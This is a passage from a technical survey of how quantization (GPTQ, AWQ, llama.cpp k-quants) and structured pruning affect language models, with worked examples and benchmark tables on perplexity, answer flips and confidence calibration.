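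GPTQ rounds one weight, w_q, and then adjusts the weights in the row that it has not yet rounded. If e is the original weight minus its rounded value, the best change to the row is

δ = −(e / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

This is the Optimal Brain Surgeon update, with the weight moving to its rounded value instead of to zero.

Take a row with two weights and H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. This H would arise from three tokens that give the first channel the values 1, 1, 0 and the second the values 0, 1, 1. Its inverse is [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]]. Suppose rounding lowers the first weight by 0.2, so that e = 0.2. Then

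δ = −(0.2 / (2/3)) × (2/3, −1/3) = (−0.2, +0.1)

The second weight moves up by 0.1. This correction changes the output errors for the three tokens from −0.2, −0.2 and 0 to −0.2, −0.1 and +0.1, which lowers the total squared error from 0.08 to 0.06. It can't remove the whole error because the two channels are active together on only some tokens.

GPTQ then rounds the second weight as well. Suppose the weights are 1.2 and 0.45 and the permitted values are whole numbers. Round-to-nearest gives 1 and 0, with a squared output error of 0.665. GPTQ rounds 1.2 to 1 and raises 0.45 to 0.55, which rounds to 1. The second weight ends up further from its original value than under round-to-nearest, but the squared output error falls to 0.465.

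An earlier version of this method rounded whichever remaining weight would add the least error, so each row had its own order and its own H⁻¹ to update. It took about an hour on an image model with 25 million weights. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order worked nearly as well on large layers. Because H depends only on the inputs, rows that follow the same order can share one H⁻¹, which cuts the work by a factor of about 4,000 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. They also delayed most of the adjustments until they had rounded a block of 128 columns, to reduce memory traffic. Accumulated numerical errors had spoiled some layers in models above a few billion weights, so they computed everything needed from H⁻¹ in advance with a *Cholesky decomposition*, a stable way of factoring a matrix.

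GPTQ used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from ordinary web pages as calibration data. It rounds the layers in order from first to last and computes each layer's inputs using the layers it has already rounded, which noticeably improved the results. Quantizing OPT-175B took 4.2 hours on one GPU.

At 4 bits, GPTQ raised the perplexity of OPT-175B from 8.34 to 8.37. Round-to-nearest raised it to 10.54, worse than the uncompressed 13-billion-weight model from the same family. At 3 bits, perplexity was 8.68 with GPTQ and about 7,300 with round-to-nearest. The 3-bit GPTQ model fitted on one 80 GB GPU instead of five and generated text about 3.25 times as fast as the uncompressed model. GPTQ's advantage over round-to-nearest was smaller on BLOOM-176B, another open model, where 4-bit perplexity was 8.21 against 8.37.

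Those tests used one scale for each row. When every 128 weights have their own scale, plain rounding does much better, as the perplexities that Lin and colleagues measured for Llama-2-7B show:

| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original (16 bits) | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Round-to-nearest | 5.73 | 6.66 |
| GPTQ | 5.69 | 6.43 |
| GPTQ, reordered | 5.63 | 6.42 |
| AWQ | 5.60 | 6.24 |

The reordered version of GPTQ rounds the columns with the largest activations first, while many other weights can still be adjusted to compensate for the error. On the first-generation Llama-7B at 3 bits, GPTQ without reordering had a perplexity of 8.81, worse than the 7.01 of plain rounding. Reordering lowered it to 6.53, so the order can matter much more than the OPT results suggested.

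GPTQ also depends more on its calibration data than AWQ does. Lin and colleagues tested 3-bit versions of OPT-6.7B on company emails. Calibrating on medical abstracts instead of emails raised GPTQ's perplexity by 4.9 and AWQ's by 0.5, probably because AWQ takes only an average activation per channel from the data. These comparisons come from AWQ's developers. The two methods can also work together. At 2 bits, OPT-2.7B had a perplexity of 28.2 with GPTQ alone and 25.7 with both methods, still far above the original model's 12.5.

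### GGUF files and names such as Q4_K_M

People who run models on personal computers often use llama.cpp, an open-source program with its own file format, GGUF. Its quantized formats round only the weights, which the program converts back when it computes, according to Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide. In 2023 Iwan Kawrakow and Georgi Gerganov added the *k-quants* family of formats in llama.cpp's *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*.

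K-quants save space by quantizing the scales too. They divide the weights into super-blocks of 256. In the format Q4_K, according to *Explanation of the new k-quant methods*, each super-block has 8 blocks of 32 weights. The program restores a weight as a × q + b, where q is its 4-bit code, a is the block's scale and b its minimum. The scale and minimum take 6 bits each, and two 16-bit numbers per super-block set their ranges. The total is

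256 × 4 + 8 × (6 + 6) + 2 × 16 = 1,152 bits

or 4.5 bits per weight. Storing each block's scale and minimum directly as 16-bit numbers would take 5.

A file name such as Q4_K_M describes a mixture of formats. "Q4" means that most weights have 4-bit codes, "K" that the file uses k-quants, and "M" that it is the medium-sized mixture. "S" stands for small and "L" for large. A larger mixture stores more of the sensitive matrices with extra bits. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists these averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

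| File type | Bits per weight | Size (GiB) | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (original) | 16.00 | 14.96 | 29 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 | 51 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.33 | 67 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 72 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.67 | 4.36 | 77 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 3.74 | 72 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 | 80 |

The number in each format's name is lower than its real average bits per weight, by more than a full bit for Q2_K. Q8_0 belongs to an older family without super-blocks. Q4_K_M generated text much faster than the original model but processed prompts slightly more slowly, at 822 tokens per second compared with 923.

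K-quants work without calibration data, but the tool can also use an *importance matrix*, a file of statistics on how strongly sample text activates each channel. Rounding then reduces the error on weights that multiply large activations, much as in AWQ. The documentation highly recommends using an importance matrix, but the file type has the same name whether or not one was used.

### What people still use in 2026

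K-quants, AWQ and GPTQ were still in use in 2026. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes them as the mainstream of post-training quantization for local use. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) compares 13 llama.cpp formats, most of them k-quants. K-quants are also applied to new models. The July 2026 build *Kimi K3 GGUF* (2026) stores the experts of a very large Chinese model in Q2_K and the dense parts in Q4_K, reducing the model from 1,454 to 865 GiB. Researchers still compare new methods with GPTQ, as in *G²PTQ* (2026).

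Such papers now cite LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant mostly for explaining the outlier problem, which remains. In *Diagnosing FP4 Inference*, Cim, Kandemir and Topcu (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B, a more recent open model. At the input to the down projection, where QuaRot adds its extra rotation, the 99.9th percentile averaged about 4.3 across layers, while the largest value averaged 310. The down projection was among the matrices most sensitive to the 4-bit formats MXFP4 and NVFP4. But the up projection, which reads from the residual stream into the MLP, was about as sensitive despite far milder outliers, so outliers explain only part of the damage.

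### Equal bits, different errors

Two builds with the same number of bits per weight can have quite different rounding errors. In the two-weight example, plain rounding stored 1 and 0, while GPTQ stored 1 and 1 using the same permitted values and storage. In a full model, such differences affect billions of weights.

The choice of rounding method can change what a model is able to do. Lin and colleagues rounded a version of CodeLlama-7B, a programming model, to 4 bits in groups of 128 weights and tested it on MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python problems. The original solved 38.5%, compared with 37.5% after round-to-nearest, 32.0% after GPTQ and 40.6% after AWQ. AWQ's lead over the original is probably due to chance, since rounding is unlikely to have improved the model, but the gap of almost 9 points between AWQ and GPTQ probably reflects a real difference.

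The method and the number of bits together do not identify a build. The 100 builds that Liu and colleagues made with random rotations differed only in which rotation was used. GPTQ's result changes with the calibration text. A GGUF file also depends on the version of the software that made it. In August 2023, llama.cpp's *Quantization imrovements for k_quants* gave more bits to two matrices in each of the first two layers of Q4_K_S files. The perplexity of a Llama-2 model fell from 6.00 to 5.91 and the file grew by under 1%, but its type was still Q4_K_S. Kawrakow later designed another format with the same 4.5 bits per weight as Q4_K but unevenly spaced values. He reports that it raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B by 1.77%, compared with 2.9% for Q4_K_S.

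Frantar and colleagues evaluated GPTQ by perplexity and accuracy, and called for a thorough study of its effect on other properties, especially bias. Refusal seems to depend on the quantization format too. Across up to six small models per format, Kadadekar found that the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 percentage points in Q4_K_M files, but by as much as 51 points in 4-bit GPTQ builds and 57 in AWQ builds. Q4_K_M uses somewhat more bits than the other two, so the comparison is not quite equal.

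## Removing heads, neurons, layers and experts, 2023 to 2026

Structured pruning removes some of a model's heads, neurons or layers, and it usually does far more damage than quantization, which leaves them all in place. Since 2023, most research on structured pruning has focused on choosing the right units to remove and retraining the model afterwards.

### Units that have to go together

In a Llama model, each MLP neuron has weights in the gate and up projection matrices, which compute its value, and in the down projection matrix. If a program scores each matrix separately, it might drop neuron 5 from the up projection but neuron 9 from the down projection. The smaller matrices still fit together, but one neuron's value is then multiplied by another neuron's weights.

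*LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) prevents this by finding *dependent groups*. If neuron j gets its input only from neuron i, or sends its output only to neuron i, then j must be removed whenever i is. The program starts from any neuron and follows these links until it finds no more, and everything it has reached forms one group. In Llama it finds three types of group: an MLP neuron; an attention head with its query, key, value and output weights; and a single channel of the residual stream, which runs through every layer.

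Ma and colleagues tested the grouping by removing 20% of the weights of the first Llama-7B. Perplexity rose from 12.6 to 19.1 when they pruned in groups, and to 68,378 when they pruned each matrix by its own scores. Retraining lowered the 68,378 only to 13,307.

In newer models with grouped-query attention, heads have to be removed in larger groups because several query heads share one key-value head. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues remove a key-value head together with all its query heads, which in Llama-3.1-8B means four query heads at a time.

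### Scoring a group by the slope of the loss

Optimal Brain Damage ignored the slope of the loss because training had brought it close to zero. Ma and colleagues measure the loss on text from outside the original training data, where the slope is not zero, and use that slope as their main signal. The first-order Taylor score of a weight w with slope g is |g × w|, and a group's score is the sum of its weights' scores.

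For a group with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and slopes 0.1 and 0.3, the products are 0.05 and −0.06, and the score is the sum of their absolute values, 0.11. Adding the products before dropping the signs would give only 0.01, because they nearly cancel. A variant of LLM-Pruner that scores whole blocks of weights this second way did worse than the simple slope score, with a perplexity of 22.3. Including an estimate of the curvature gave 19.8, which was about as good as the simple slope score.

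Ten passages of 128 tokens were enough to compute the gradients. Removing the groups with the smallest weights gave a perplexity of 582, far worse than the 27.5 from removing groups at random. Magnitude pruning had worked well on AlexNet with retraining, but it worked poorly for removing whole units of a language model without retraining.

The pruned model's average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 56.7%. Ma and colleagues then retrained it with *LoRA*, which freezes the weights and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each weight matrix. Three hours of retraining on one GPU, with about 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, raised accuracy to 59.2%. The pruned model took about 16% less time to run.

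The method's drawback is that it stores a gradient for every weight. *TriSP* (2026) describes LoRAPrune, a successor that instead estimates the scores from the small LoRA matrices and can prune a 65-billion-weight Llama on a single GPU.

### Deleting directions from the residual stream

LLM-Pruner did badly when it removed channels of the residual stream. Perplexity reached 74.6 at the same 20% pruning, probably because every layer has to lose the same channels, including the first and last layers, which tolerate little pruning. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *SliceGPT* that deleting only a few of the rows or columns with the smallest norms raised perplexity into the thousands.

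Their solution was to rotate the stream first. QuaRot, described earlier, uses a rotation to spread large values evenly over the channels. SliceGPT does the opposite and uses one that concentrates the activations in as few channels as possible. It runs calibration text through the model, collects the activations X at each point between blocks, and computes

C = XᵀX

SliceGPT uses principal component analysis to choose the rotation Q, which consists of the eigenvectors of C sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. After the rotation, the last channels carry very little of the signal, so SliceGPT deletes them along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

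Suppose a stream with two channels takes the values (3, 3.2) and (−2, −1.9). Both channels matter equally. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees turns them into about (4.38, 0.14) and (−2.76, 0.07), so the second channel can now be removed with almost no loss.

The best rotation differs from block to block. SliceGPT therefore gives each block its own Q and inserts a small extra matrix into the residual stream to convert between them, which costs some time during inference. The perplexities that Ashkboos and colleagues report for Llama-2 show that larger models suffer less:

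| Model | Original | 25% sliced | 30% sliced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 7.24 | 8.12 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.88 | 6.30 | 6.99 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 4.60 | 5.05 |

At 25% pruning, the 70-billion-parameter model kept 96% of its accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks, or 99% after a short LoRA retraining. It also ran on three GPUs instead of four and took 110 milliseconds per token instead of 125.

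But the table also shows that the 70-billion model sliced by 30%, which still has about 51.6 billion weights, predicts text slightly worse than the uncompressed 13-billion model. Retraining on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, recovered much more accuracy than retraining on Wikipedia text, which Ashkboos and colleagues attribute to Alpaca's similarity to the benchmarks.

### Removing whole layers

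To choose which layers to delete, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, rank them by *block influence*, which is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input x and its output y, averaged over many tokens:

BI = 1 − average of (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

If a layer receives (3, 4) and adds (1, −1), its output is (4, 3). The dot product of input and output is 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the block influence is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. A layer that turned (3, 4) into (6, 8) would score zero despite doubling the vector, because block influence depends only on direction.

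ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest scores, most of them in the later part of the model. Men and colleagues compared it with LLM-Pruner after each method had removed about a quarter of the weights, with no retraining. The benchmarks included XSum, which tests summarizing news articles, and MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Method | MMLU | XSum |
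|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| | ShortGPT | 44.0 | 0.7 |
| | LLM-Pruner | 23.3 | 11.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | Original | 55.0 | 23.5 |
| | ShortGPT | 54.7 | 17.6 |
| | LLM-Pruner | 25.2 | 19.2 |

(For ShortGPT on the larger model, the paper's text gives an MMLU score of 52.2 rather than 54.7.) Men and colleagues conclude that language models have more redundancy in depth than in width. Their average over 13 benchmarks supports this, but their XSum results contradict it. After losing nine of its 32 layers, the 7-billion-parameter model could still choose correct exam answers but could hardly write a summary.

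In the same month, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) reported a similar split in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They removed the run of consecutive layers whose input and output were closest in angle, then "healed" the model with LoRA training on at most 328 million tokens of web text. Llama-2 models kept nearly all their MMLU accuracy until about half the layers were gone, then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came with about 35% of layers removed for Mistral 7B and about 20% for the first Qwen models.

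Unlike on MMLU, Llama-2-70B lost accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) and HellaSwag (common-sense reasoning) as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the early layers store most of the knowledge and the deeper layers do more complex computation. They ruled out another explanation, that small errors add up over a long answer, because the pruned model's MMLU accuracy held up even when it wrote out its reasoning first.

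### A low score can hide an essential layer

Block influence measures how much a layer changes its input, not how much the model's accuracy depends on that change. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that a layer with an arbitrarily low score can still be essential. They construct a transformer that answers every question in a dataset correctly, but gets every one wrong when its lowest-scoring layer is removed, because later layers amplify the small change that layer makes.

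Layer 16 of OLMo, an open research model, has a low block influence, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. Across the middle layers, the correlation between block influence and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, where −1 would mean perfect prediction.

Hinostroza and colleagues propose ranking layers by removing each in turn and measuring the model's accuracy directly. With this ranking, Llama-3-8B could lose 22% of its layers and stay above 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, which weakens the claim that reasoning needs every layer. But they chose the layers using HellaSwag's own training questions, and a layer's importance varied a lot by task. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on a maths dataset and 1% on a programming one. So a ranking by accuracy is only as general as the questions used to produce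 it. Some newer methods score units by their part in a circuit, the subset of components behind one behaviour, which also requires choosing a task.

### Why attention is cheaper to remove than the MLP

A layer's two halves can also go separately. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, cite results by He and colleagues, who removed either eight attention halves or eight MLP halves from two models and averaged accuracy over several tasks:

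| Model | Original | 8 attention halves removed | 8 MLP halves removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.534 |
| Llama | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.619 |

In Mistral 7B, though, an MLP half has about 176 million weights and an attention half about 42 million, so eight MLP halves make up 19% of the model and eight attention halves less than 5%. Removing attention still does less damage per weight removed, by a factor of six or seven. Removing eight of the model's 32 attention halves also shrinks its key-value cache by a quarter, which matters more than the saving in weights when texts are long.

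One reason attention heads can be removed with little loss of accuracy is that many do very little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) studies heads that put most of their attention on the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the content. Removing these heads left accuracy close to the original, while removing other heads sometimes lowered it. These heads cluster in the deeper layers, where block influence is also low. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) mentions another possible reason: in deep models, the vectors for different tokens can become so alike that mixing them changes little.

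Men and colleagues found that removing the attention half of Llama-2-7B's last layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 7.65, while removing the MLP half raised it from 7.60 to 12.35. They think the final MLP is part of the output stage that picks the next token.

These results come from removing whole attention sublayers, mostly late ones, and do not show that every layer can lose some of its heads without harm. When NVIDIA researchers concentrated their width pruning on attention heads, accuracy fell sharply and distillation did not restore it. Tropeano and colleagues found that removing attention can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy.

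### Retraining the pruned model

LoRA on a few thousand examples repairs light damage, but heavier pruning needs something closer to a new training run. Sheared LLaMA (2023) prunes a Llama-2 model to a chosen smaller shape and then continues ordinary pretraining. NVIDIA's Minitron (2024) instead uses *distillation*, in which the pruned model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that the original model (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. This gives the student much more information per token than the correct answer alone. Pruning and distillation can then be repeated.

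A later NVIDIA paper, *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, shows what the loop preserves and loses. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) started with Qwen3-32B and the narrow task of sorting financial headlines into 35 event types. In each round, they generated candidate models of different depths and widths, using block influence to choose layers and activation measures to choose neurons and heads, then distilled the best candidate. The full training set has about 2.6 billion tokens.

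The loop reduced the model to 16% of its weights and kept useful accuracy on the headlines, but general knowledge collapsed much earlier. Distillation on the teacher's labels alone made general knowledge worse than pruning had left it, while also training on the teacher's written reasoning recovered some of it. A developer who tests such a model only on the target task would miss most of this damage.

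Much less data can be enough to restore performance when less of the model is removed. Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, pruned the language part of three vision-language models and recovered more than 95% of the original performance with 5% of the original training data. Combining ordinary fine-tuning with matching the teacher model's internal activations worked best.

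### Learning from the student's own answers

A student trained only on the teacher's answers may continue poorly after its own mistakes. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates the answers instead, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token. This works badly if pruning has left the student incoherent. For instance, when the student starts repeating itself, the teacher may also predict more repetition, so its feedback doesn't correct the problem.

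In *RECAL*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to preserve more of the student's ability before training starts. They prune a trial copy, run it on the teacher's answers, and measure how far its probabilities differ from the teacher's at each token. A fifth of the tokens account for more than 80% of the total difference. They then return to the original model and recompute the neuron scores, weighting each token by its share of that difference.

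Suppose an answer has three tokens with damage 0.1, 0.1 and 1.8, which get weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. Without the weights, a neuron that contributes 10, 10 and 0 to the three tokens averages 6.7, and one that contributes 1, 1 and 8 averages 3.3. With the weights, the first scores 1.0 and the second 7.3, so ReCal keeps the neuron that ordinary scoring would remove.

Jiang and colleagues removed about 25% of Qwen3-8B's weights, all from MLP neurons, and tested it on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students. The figures are average accuracy over the 2024 to 2026 exams. The Wanda row uses Wanda's score adapted to whole neurons, and ReCal builds on it.

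| Method | After pruning | After training on the teacher's answers | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Pruner | 0.1% | 7.9% | 12.4% |
| Minitron | 0.0% | 7.1% | 14.0% |
| Wanda | 2.2% | 36.8% | 41.7% |
| ReCal | 25.7% | 45.8% | 48.5% |

The original model scores 61.4%. The students were all the same size and had the same training, so the choice of neurons clearly matters even after two stages of training. Part of ReCal's lead may come from its calibration text, because it used complete answers while the other methods used only prompts. When Jiang and colleagues added ReCal to four pruning methods on two models, instruction following got worse in all eight cases.

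The same experiments include a comparison that is unfavorable to pruning in general. The unpruned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about two thirds as many weights as the pruned 8-billion model, scores 54.4% on AIME. Its developers trained it differently, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but anyone who only wants a smaller model would do better to download Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Pruning makes more sense when no good model of the required size exists.

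### Choosing depth and width together

Most of these methods rank a model's parts by importance and remove the least important until the model is small enough. This can waste space when the parts differ in size. Suppose there is room for a total size of 6, and the model has one part of size 4 and importance 5, and two parts that each have size 3 and importance 4. Keeping the most important part leaves no room for either of the others, so the total importance is 5. Keeping the two smaller parts gives a total importance of 8.

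This is the knapsack problem from computer science, which Goel, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) solve with a standard exact algorithm in *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization*. For each layer, their method, Sniper, keeps the attention half, the MLP half, both or neither. It then trims neurons from the remaining MLPs to reach the target size. The solution is optimal only for the given importance scores, which are estimates.

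They compared it with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 25% removal. The figures give the share of the original's performance that each build kept, averaged over 18 tasks:

| Method | What it removes | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SliceGPT | Stream channels | 62.1% | 72.5% |
| LLM-Pruner | Heads and neurons | 64.6% | 75.1% |
| ShortGPT | Layers | 57.5% | 88.5% |
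| ReplaceMe | Layers, with a linear map in their place | 74.9% | 88.9% |
| Sniper | Layers, halves and neurons | 77.0% | 87.3% |

Without retraining, Sniper is best and ShortGPT is last, but retraining brings ShortGPT to within half a point of first. At 35% removal, Sniper scores 77.3% after retraining and ShortGPT scores 77.0%. If a developer plans to retrain, careful selection of layers seems to matter less than these methods' inventors suggest, at least for tasks like these. Few of the 18 tasks require a long answer, though, and ReCal's choice of neurons made a large difference on long answers. Huang and colleagues also found that removing layers hurt complex reasoning more than removing heads and neurons did.

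### Removing experts

An expert is a natural unit to remove from a mixture-of-experts model because it has its own matrices, and the only other part to delete is the router's output for that expert. The router still sends each token to the same number of experts, so the saving is almost entirely in memory.

Counting how often the router picks an expert is a crude measure of its importance, because an expert may get many tokens and contribute little to each. REAP, a method from 2025, instead multiplies the router's weight for the expert by the length of the expert's output vector and averages this over the tokens the expert receives. Any such score depends on the calibration text, so an expert that handles Korean or medical questions will score low if the text contains neither.

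Pruning methods for dense models don't always work on mixture-of-experts models. When Goel and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, they had to leave out SliceGPT because it can't handle the routing. Sniper does run on the model, but it chooses among the attention and MLP halves of layers rather than individual experts.

### SparseGPT and Wanda

Most studies of how pruning affects safety or interpretability use neither layers nor experts. They use two unstructured methods from 2023, SparseGPT and Wanda.

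SparseGPT is GPTQ with zero in place of the rounded value, as Ashkboos and colleagues explain. It adjusts the later weights in a row in the same way. Wanda simplifies this by keeping only the diagonal of the matrix H, which holds each channel's total squared activation. The Optimal Brain Damage score then ranks weights in the same order as

|w| × ‖x‖

where x contains the channel's activations over all the calibration tokens. A weight of 0.1 on a channel with ‖x‖ = 20 scores 2, and a weight of 0.5 on a channel with ‖x‖ = 1 scores 0.5, so Wanda removes the larger weight. With no interactions left in H, it has no corrections to make to the other weights, and this makes it very fast.

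Both methods leave every head, neuron and layer in place. A researcher who has found a refusal direction at layer 12 of the original model can look for it at layer 12 of the Wanda-pruned model. ShortGPT may have deleted that layer, and SliceGPT rotates its coordinates and deletes some of them. The amount of damage also differs. At 50% pruning, Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues measured a perplexity of 14,208 for ShortGPT on Llama-3.1-8B without retraining, compared with the 7.8 given earlier for Wanda on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Evidence that a safety behaviour or a circuit survives Wanda is therefore weak evidence that it would survive the removal of whole units.

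## Stable accuracy, changed answers and confidence, 2024 to 2026

Most compression papers report average scores and treat a compressed model as successful if its accuracy matches the original's. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared the original and compressed models' answers one by one. In their main comparison of six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights left almost all answers unchanged.

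A *flip* is an item on which a build's answer differs from the original's. The *net shift* is the change in a score after flips in opposite directions cancel. Accuracy, bias scores and refusal rates show only the net shift. Hooker and colleagues had found similar hidden changes in pruned image classifiers, and Dutta and colleagues found them in language models with nearly every scheme they tried. Dutta and colleagues count only flips between right and wrong answers. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise their figures for MMLU, the set of exam questions, by 43%.

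### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

A compressed model can gain about as many correct answers as it loses, even though a wrong answer to a four-option question can also change to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this balance with the *top margin*, the difference between the probabilities of the best and second-best options. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. The model is less sure of its wrong answers, so they change more easily. One 4-bit build changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones.

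Suppose the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At those rates, the build changes 30 right answers and about 53 wrong ones. If a third of the 53 change to the correct option, as they would by chance, the build gains 18 correct answers. The share is usually higher because the correct option is often the model's second choice. If half change to the correct option, the build gains 26. Accuracy then falls by 0.4 to 1.2 points, although about 83 answers have changed.

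Harder tests have more flips. The same 4-bit scheme flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU and 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. On GSM8K, where the model writes out several steps of working, 8-bit and 4-bit builds flipped 12% to 30%. Flips also rose steadily as Dutta and colleagues pruned Llama-2-13B, either by removing layers or by zeroing more of its weights with Wanda, even while MMLU accuracy hardly moved.

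A flip from wrong to right is an improvement, so a build with a high flip rate is not necessarily worse. Some flips come from arbitrary choices in making the build. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found flips in 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions by 8-bit vision models that kept their accuracy. Two builds that differed only in their 256 calibration inputs disagreed about as often. Dutta and colleagues argue that flips still matter because users expect a compressed model to be a drop-in replacement. They had GPT-4 grade the builds' replies on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and builds with many flips scored significantly worse than the original, a loss that did not show up in multiple-choice accuracy.

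### Uncertain answers go first

The mechanism is easiest to see with two options. Let the gap be the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

m = ln(p₁ / p₂)

If the original model gives option A 52% and option B 48%, the log-probability gap is ln(0.52 / 0.48) = 0.08. If it gives them 90% and 10%, the gap is ln 9 = 2.20. If compression lowers both gaps by 0.2, the first becomes −0.12, so A falls to 47% and the answer changes to B. The second becomes 2.00, which leaves A at 88% and the answer unchanged. If compression instead raised both gaps by 0.2, neither answer would change.

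Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, turns this into an estimate of the flip rate. If shifts go up as often as down, and are small compared with the spread of the gaps, then

flip rate ≈ ½ × (density of gaps near zero) × (average size of shift)

For example, if 2% of decisions have a gap below 0.1, the density is 0.2 per unit, and shifts averaging 0.2 would flip about 2% of decisions. The same build can therefore match the original model's decisions more often on easy text than on hard text, where more gaps are close to zero.

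Felicio measured next-token choices in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. The methods included GPTQ, AWQ, Wanda and layer removal. Among decisions with small gaps, the typical copy narrowed the gap in 50.4% and widened it in the rest, as the estimate assumes. The flip rate closely followed the *total variation* between the original's and the copy's predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities. The typical ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05. Compression reports more often give KL divergence, another measure of the distance between predictions. When Felicio compared builds tested on different models and texts, the build with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%.

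Some choices are so close that almost any change can flip them. In the 16-bit models that Felicio tested, the two leading tokens typically had exactly equal scores at about 1% of steps. Close choices also flip easily in *diffusion language models*, which can fill in tokens out of order. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) rounded the weights and activations of two such models to 4 bits. About half of the token choices with a margin below 0.1 flipped (47% in one model and 51% in the other).

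### Predicting which answers will flip

Some answers have narrow margins even before compression, so the original model alone can show which answers are at risk. In *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose that low-bit rounding also shrinks the margins. Other evidence is mixed. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small model that picks one option from a list, found that margins shifted by a constant amount instead. *HiFA4* (2026) did find narrower margins after plain 4-bit rounding in the attention computation, even on questions that the original and both quantized versions answered correctly. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), which studied models that score other models' answers, found that the shrinking depends on the quantizer.

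Felicio's even split between upward and downward shifts may be compatible with shrinking gaps, though the two seem to conflict. If every gap shrank by 10%, a gap of 2.20 would lose 0.22, but a gap of 0.08 would lose only 0.008, too little to notice among shifts of 0.2. Proportional shrinking cannot flip an answer on its own, because a positive gap stays positive, but it makes the answer easier for other errors to flip.

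The original model's margin predicts well which answers will flip, as long as the build has kept most of its accuracy. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* reports that, for text models at 8 bits, a flipped input had a smaller margin than an unflipped one in at least 98% of pairs. The margin was of little use for builds that had lost much of their accuracy, because they flipped confident answers too. Dutta and colleagues' 8-bit SmoothQuant build of Yi-34B is probably one of these, since it changed 36% of the original's correct MMLU answers. They set α to 0.5, which SmoothQuant's developers had found too low for Llama models.

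The margin determines how large a shift is needed to change an answer, but the size of the shift also varies between inputs. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on web text and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.82. A passage that produces large errors with one method is therefore likely to do so with another. The size of the original model's residual-stream vectors helped predict which passages would produce large errors.

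### Equal accuracy, different confidence

A build can also keep every answer and change how sure it is of them. *Confidence calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

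ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Suppose two models give the same answers to 100 questions and get 80 right. Both are more confident in their answers to the same 50 questions. They get 48 of those right and 32 of the other 50.

| | Accuracy | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surer half | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Less sure half | 64% | 65% | 85% |

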